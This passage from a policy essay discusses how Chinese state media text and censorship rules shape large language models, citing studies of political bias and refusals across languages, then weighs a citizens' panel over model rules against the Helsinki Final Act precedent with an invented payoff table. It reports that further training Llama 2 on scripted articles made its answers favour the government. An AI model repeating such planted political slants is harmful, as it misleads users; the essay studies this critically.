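In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state media reach models as training text. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training, for long passages that matched about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and nearly 200,000 from a Party study app. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from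 about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2, further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they did so about half the time.

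The pattern extends beyond China. In 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They cover services for the public in mainland China and allow the authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that do not comply.

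CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of 2,000 questions that developers must pass before launching a model. The model must handle at least 90% of the questions acceptably, by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The test is now part of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an introduction to the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard.

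In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the other five refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the difference was not mainly technical, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that China's rules caused it.

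The effects reach users outside China. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checks how often models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of those talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST is not a neutral judge, however. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did, and also quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

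The CEIAS experiment is more surprising because most of its questions were about other countries. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. When he asked how Australia viewed the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised China's development "under the leadership of the Communist Party". On the ten most affected topics, content about China replaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. An AI model scored the answers, and the author asked each question only once.

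Newer models vary more. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. A version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. But most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov's scoring counts praise of the Chinese government as a lean "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so another judge might score the answers differently.

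A citizens' panel could change some of this by recommending, for example, that a model give the same account of a political event in every language. If the developer trained its model to do so, the Chinese government would lose an advantage that it now gets without giving anything up. That advantage is part of its walk-away value, so it would count the new rule as a loss.

### The Helsinki bargain

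The closest precedent is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. The Soviet government had been proposing a European security conference since 1954. It mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, including the one that divided Germany. Western governments needed the conference much less, so they could ask for something in return.

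During nearly two years of talks in Geneva, the members of the European Community made most of the demands for commitments on "human contacts" and information. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, thought little of these at first. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was impatient for a closing summit, and Western delegates used his impatience to win wording that Soviet diplomats had long resisted.

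None of the promises in the final text were legally binding. The signatories declared Europe's frontiers inviolable and agreed not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. They also promised to respect human rights, to treat requests to rejoin relatives abroad "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", and to make foreign newspapers easier to obtain.

Soviet leaders knew these clauses were risky. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several members of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, objected to them. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko argued that the recognition of borders mattered most, and that on the rest "we are masters in our own house". The text also recognised each state's right to determine its own laws, and Moscow expected to use this as a defence.

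In the Helsinki Final Act, Western governments gave the Soviet government recognition in return for promises about its own people. The West wanted contact between citizens, and the Soviet side conceded it. President Gerald Ford lost political standing at home over the agreement because Americans of Baltic and East European descent accused him of accepting Soviet rule over their homelands. Ronald Reagan also attacked the agreement, then ran against Ford for the Republican nomination.

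The Final Act required every signatory to publish the text, and the Party newspaper *Pravda* printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to monitor whether their government was keeping its promises. They collected complaints from Soviet citizens and sent reports to the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 about 240 Czechoslovaks, including the playwright Václav Havel, published Charter 77, which called on their government to honor the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants it had ratified.

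The Soviet and Czechoslovak governments responded with arrests. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. When the Moscow group dissolved itself in September 1982, only three members were still free to work. The Soviet government had stopped jamming several Western radio stations in 1973, during the talks, but resumed jamming in August 1980 when strikes spread in Poland.

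Western governments still gained something to bargain with, because the signatories had agreed to hold review meetings. At the first, which opened in Belgrade in 1977, the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the cases of individual prisoners. At a later one in Vienna, the Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev wanted approval to host a human rights conference in Moscow. The United States withheld its consent until January 1989 while it pressed for the release of political prisoners and an end to jamming. American diplomats could use Soviet dissidents' reports even though they could not direct the dissidents. This is another exception to premise 2, and the government that benefited was a rival of the dissidents' own.

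Historians disagree about how much the Final Act mattered and how much the West conceded to get it. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that it gave opposition movements a standard their rulers had publicly accepted, and that this helped end communist rule. Sarah Snyder later emphasised the network that carried complaints from dissidents to Western officials, and its influence on Gorbachev's reforms. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin argued that organised opposition hardly existed outside Poland, and that most of the regimes collapsed because their own elites had run out of money and confidence. Richard Davy has argued that the West conceded little on borders in return for the promises about citizens, because West Germany had already accepted the existing borders in treaties and the Final Act still allowed peaceful changes by agreement.

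### Which governments gain

The same channel can therefore benefit one government and harm another, mainly because of how much criticism each already faces. In an open country, newspapers, courts and opposition parties criticise the government every day, so an assembly would add little more. In a closed country, a few citizens who spoke freely abroad about a famine or a massacre might say things that nobody can publish at home.

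Open governments have reasons to keep other countries' official stories out of the models their people use. The CEIAS report cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek concealed important information about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested how 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the same model could give substantively different answers in Chinese and English. Chinese models reach users abroad mostly through other companies' products. According to *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 39% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in the first half of 2025.

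To add these effects to the invented example, suppose an open middle power and a closed state each still need compensation worth 30 to accept restraint. The closed government disagrees with most of its citizens about model rules, so the panel's influence is worth -5 to it.

| | Open middle power | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over model rules | 5 | -5 |
| Gain from a rival's citizens speaking freely | 15 | 2 |
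| Loss from its own citizens speaking freely | -3 | -40 |
| N (sum of the two rows above) | 12 | -38 |
| Value of the panel | 17 | -43 |
| Still missing from the 30 | 13 | 73 |

The panel partly compensates the open government for restraint, and would do so fully if the rival's exposure were worth 28 instead of 15. For the closed government, the panel raises the compensation needed for restraint from 100 to 143, and the offering state would have to make up the difference in money, access or security.

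An offering state that promised the citizens of a one-party state a say would be repeating what the West asked for in 1975. It should include the panel only if it valued the panel at more than the extra 43 it would have to pay. China is the hardest case because it has the strongest AI programme outside the United States and its restraint probably matters most to any agreement.

The Soviet government accepted the Helsinki clauses partly because it thought it could ignore them. A closed government today might think the same and ask for little in return for accepting the channel, but it can also learn from what happened after Helsinki. Document No. 9, an internal Chinese Communist Party directive from 2013, listed civil society, "universal values" and Western ideas of journalism among the trends that officials should resist.

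The open government's gain depends on whether the closed one takes part freely. A middle power that accepted restraint could not make China or Russia admit the organisers of an assembly. If the chance that its rival took part freely were only 20%, the expected gain would be 3 instead of 15. N would then be 0, and the panel would be worth the same 5 as before. The gain is also hard to reserve for states that accept restraint, since an assembly that exposed a rival would benefit all of that rival's competitors, including those that had refused restraint.

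### Members who repeat the official line

A closed government could frighten its citizens into silence or help choose the members, as some governments could for the 2021 climate assembly. This would reduce both its own loss and its rival's gain. But it would not restore the old position, because obedient members would bring the official story into the rules.

Members might do this without any pressure. Chinese respondents regularly report very high trust in their central government, and though some probably hide their doubts, many may sincerely want a model to describe Taiwan as part of China. In an assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, China would have about 170 members and Taiwan about 3. A Taiwanese government that joined to weaken Beijing's story might instead bring it to a new audience. Its N would then be negative, even though Taiwan is an open society.

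The Helsinki precedent is a poor guide here, because the members of Orlov's group volunteered, knowing the risks. A lottery would mostly select people who had never challenged their government and did not intend to. The channel would therefore help a rival more in a country where many people were already discontented, and that country's government would have the most reason to keep the organisers out.

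A say over foreign models might also fail to benefit the people it was meant for. China blocked ChatGPT in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu, and the Interim Measures provide for action against other foreign services that break the content rules. People in mainland China would therefore have trouble using a model their fellow citizens had helped to shape, and Chinese speakers elsewhere would benefit more. The Helsinki promises reached Soviet readers because the Soviet government had agreed to publish them. An offering state that wanted a similar effect would have to ask for both publication and access, and make concessions in return.

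### What an open government loses

Open governments also care what models say about them. Knight (2025) argued in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* that American AI, unlike Chinese AI, "is not legally mandated to generate outputs favoring a specific regime". Three months later President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to avoid. The order covers only government purchases and does not require models to praise anyone, so the difference Knight describes remains large. But the order shows that an elected government may also want to decide which political views a model should avoid.

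A foreign panel could embarrass such a government over a colonial war or its treatment of migrants, but it would usually lose less than a closed government would, because its critics already say these things in public. Many of the countries whose restraint an agreement might seek lie between open and closed. India and Turkey, for example, hold competitive elections but rank low for press freedom. Either might welcome a channel for a rival's citizens and resent one for its own, so the sign of N would depend on which effect was larger.

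### Direct deals for local models

A government that wants more influence over what AI tells its people may prefer to arrange it with a developer. Two Chinese companies, 01.AI and DeepSeek, built a national AI model for Kazakhstan, according to *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026). Semafor reported from a UN technology summit in July 2026 that Tanzania was developing a model that local start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American technology, and that Cameroon was testing a small model for its civil servants. At the summit, Chinese officials and executives promoted free open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere.

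A closed government gets most of what it wants from such a deal. It can influence the content and does not have to let its citizens speak abroad. Kazakhstan and Tanzania made these arrangements without having to accept AI restraint, so a similar arrangement is part of the walk-away value of any government that could make one.

Open governments face a harder choice, because a local model built on a Chinese one may keep some of Beijing's positions. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, reports that a version of DeepSeek that governments outside China had tried to retrain could still give problematic answers on Beijing's most sensitive subjects. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports more encouraging research by CTGT, a start-up, which used 152 pairs of prompts to compare Chinese models with smaller "student" models trained on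 their output. The smaller models did not always inherit the censorship. CTGT has a commercial interest in that result, but open models at least let a government try to remove what it dislikes.

Governments also have simpler ways to limit the spread of a rival's narrative. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to the Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (2026), which also reports an estimated 171 million downloads of DeepSeek's app in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026. Such a ban keeps the rival's model away from a government's own staff but doesn't affect people in the rival's country, so a government that wants to reach them would still have a reason to value the channel.

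American models create a different kind of dependence, on US export policy. In June 2026, sudden US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models seriously disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them, according to Semafor. A citizens' panel on the models' rules would not have kept the service running.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists loss of access and the values embedded in foreign models among the risks of depending on the United States or China. It recommends that middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. A government that did this would have much more say over the models' values than a panel could give it, but it would have to refuse AI restraint.
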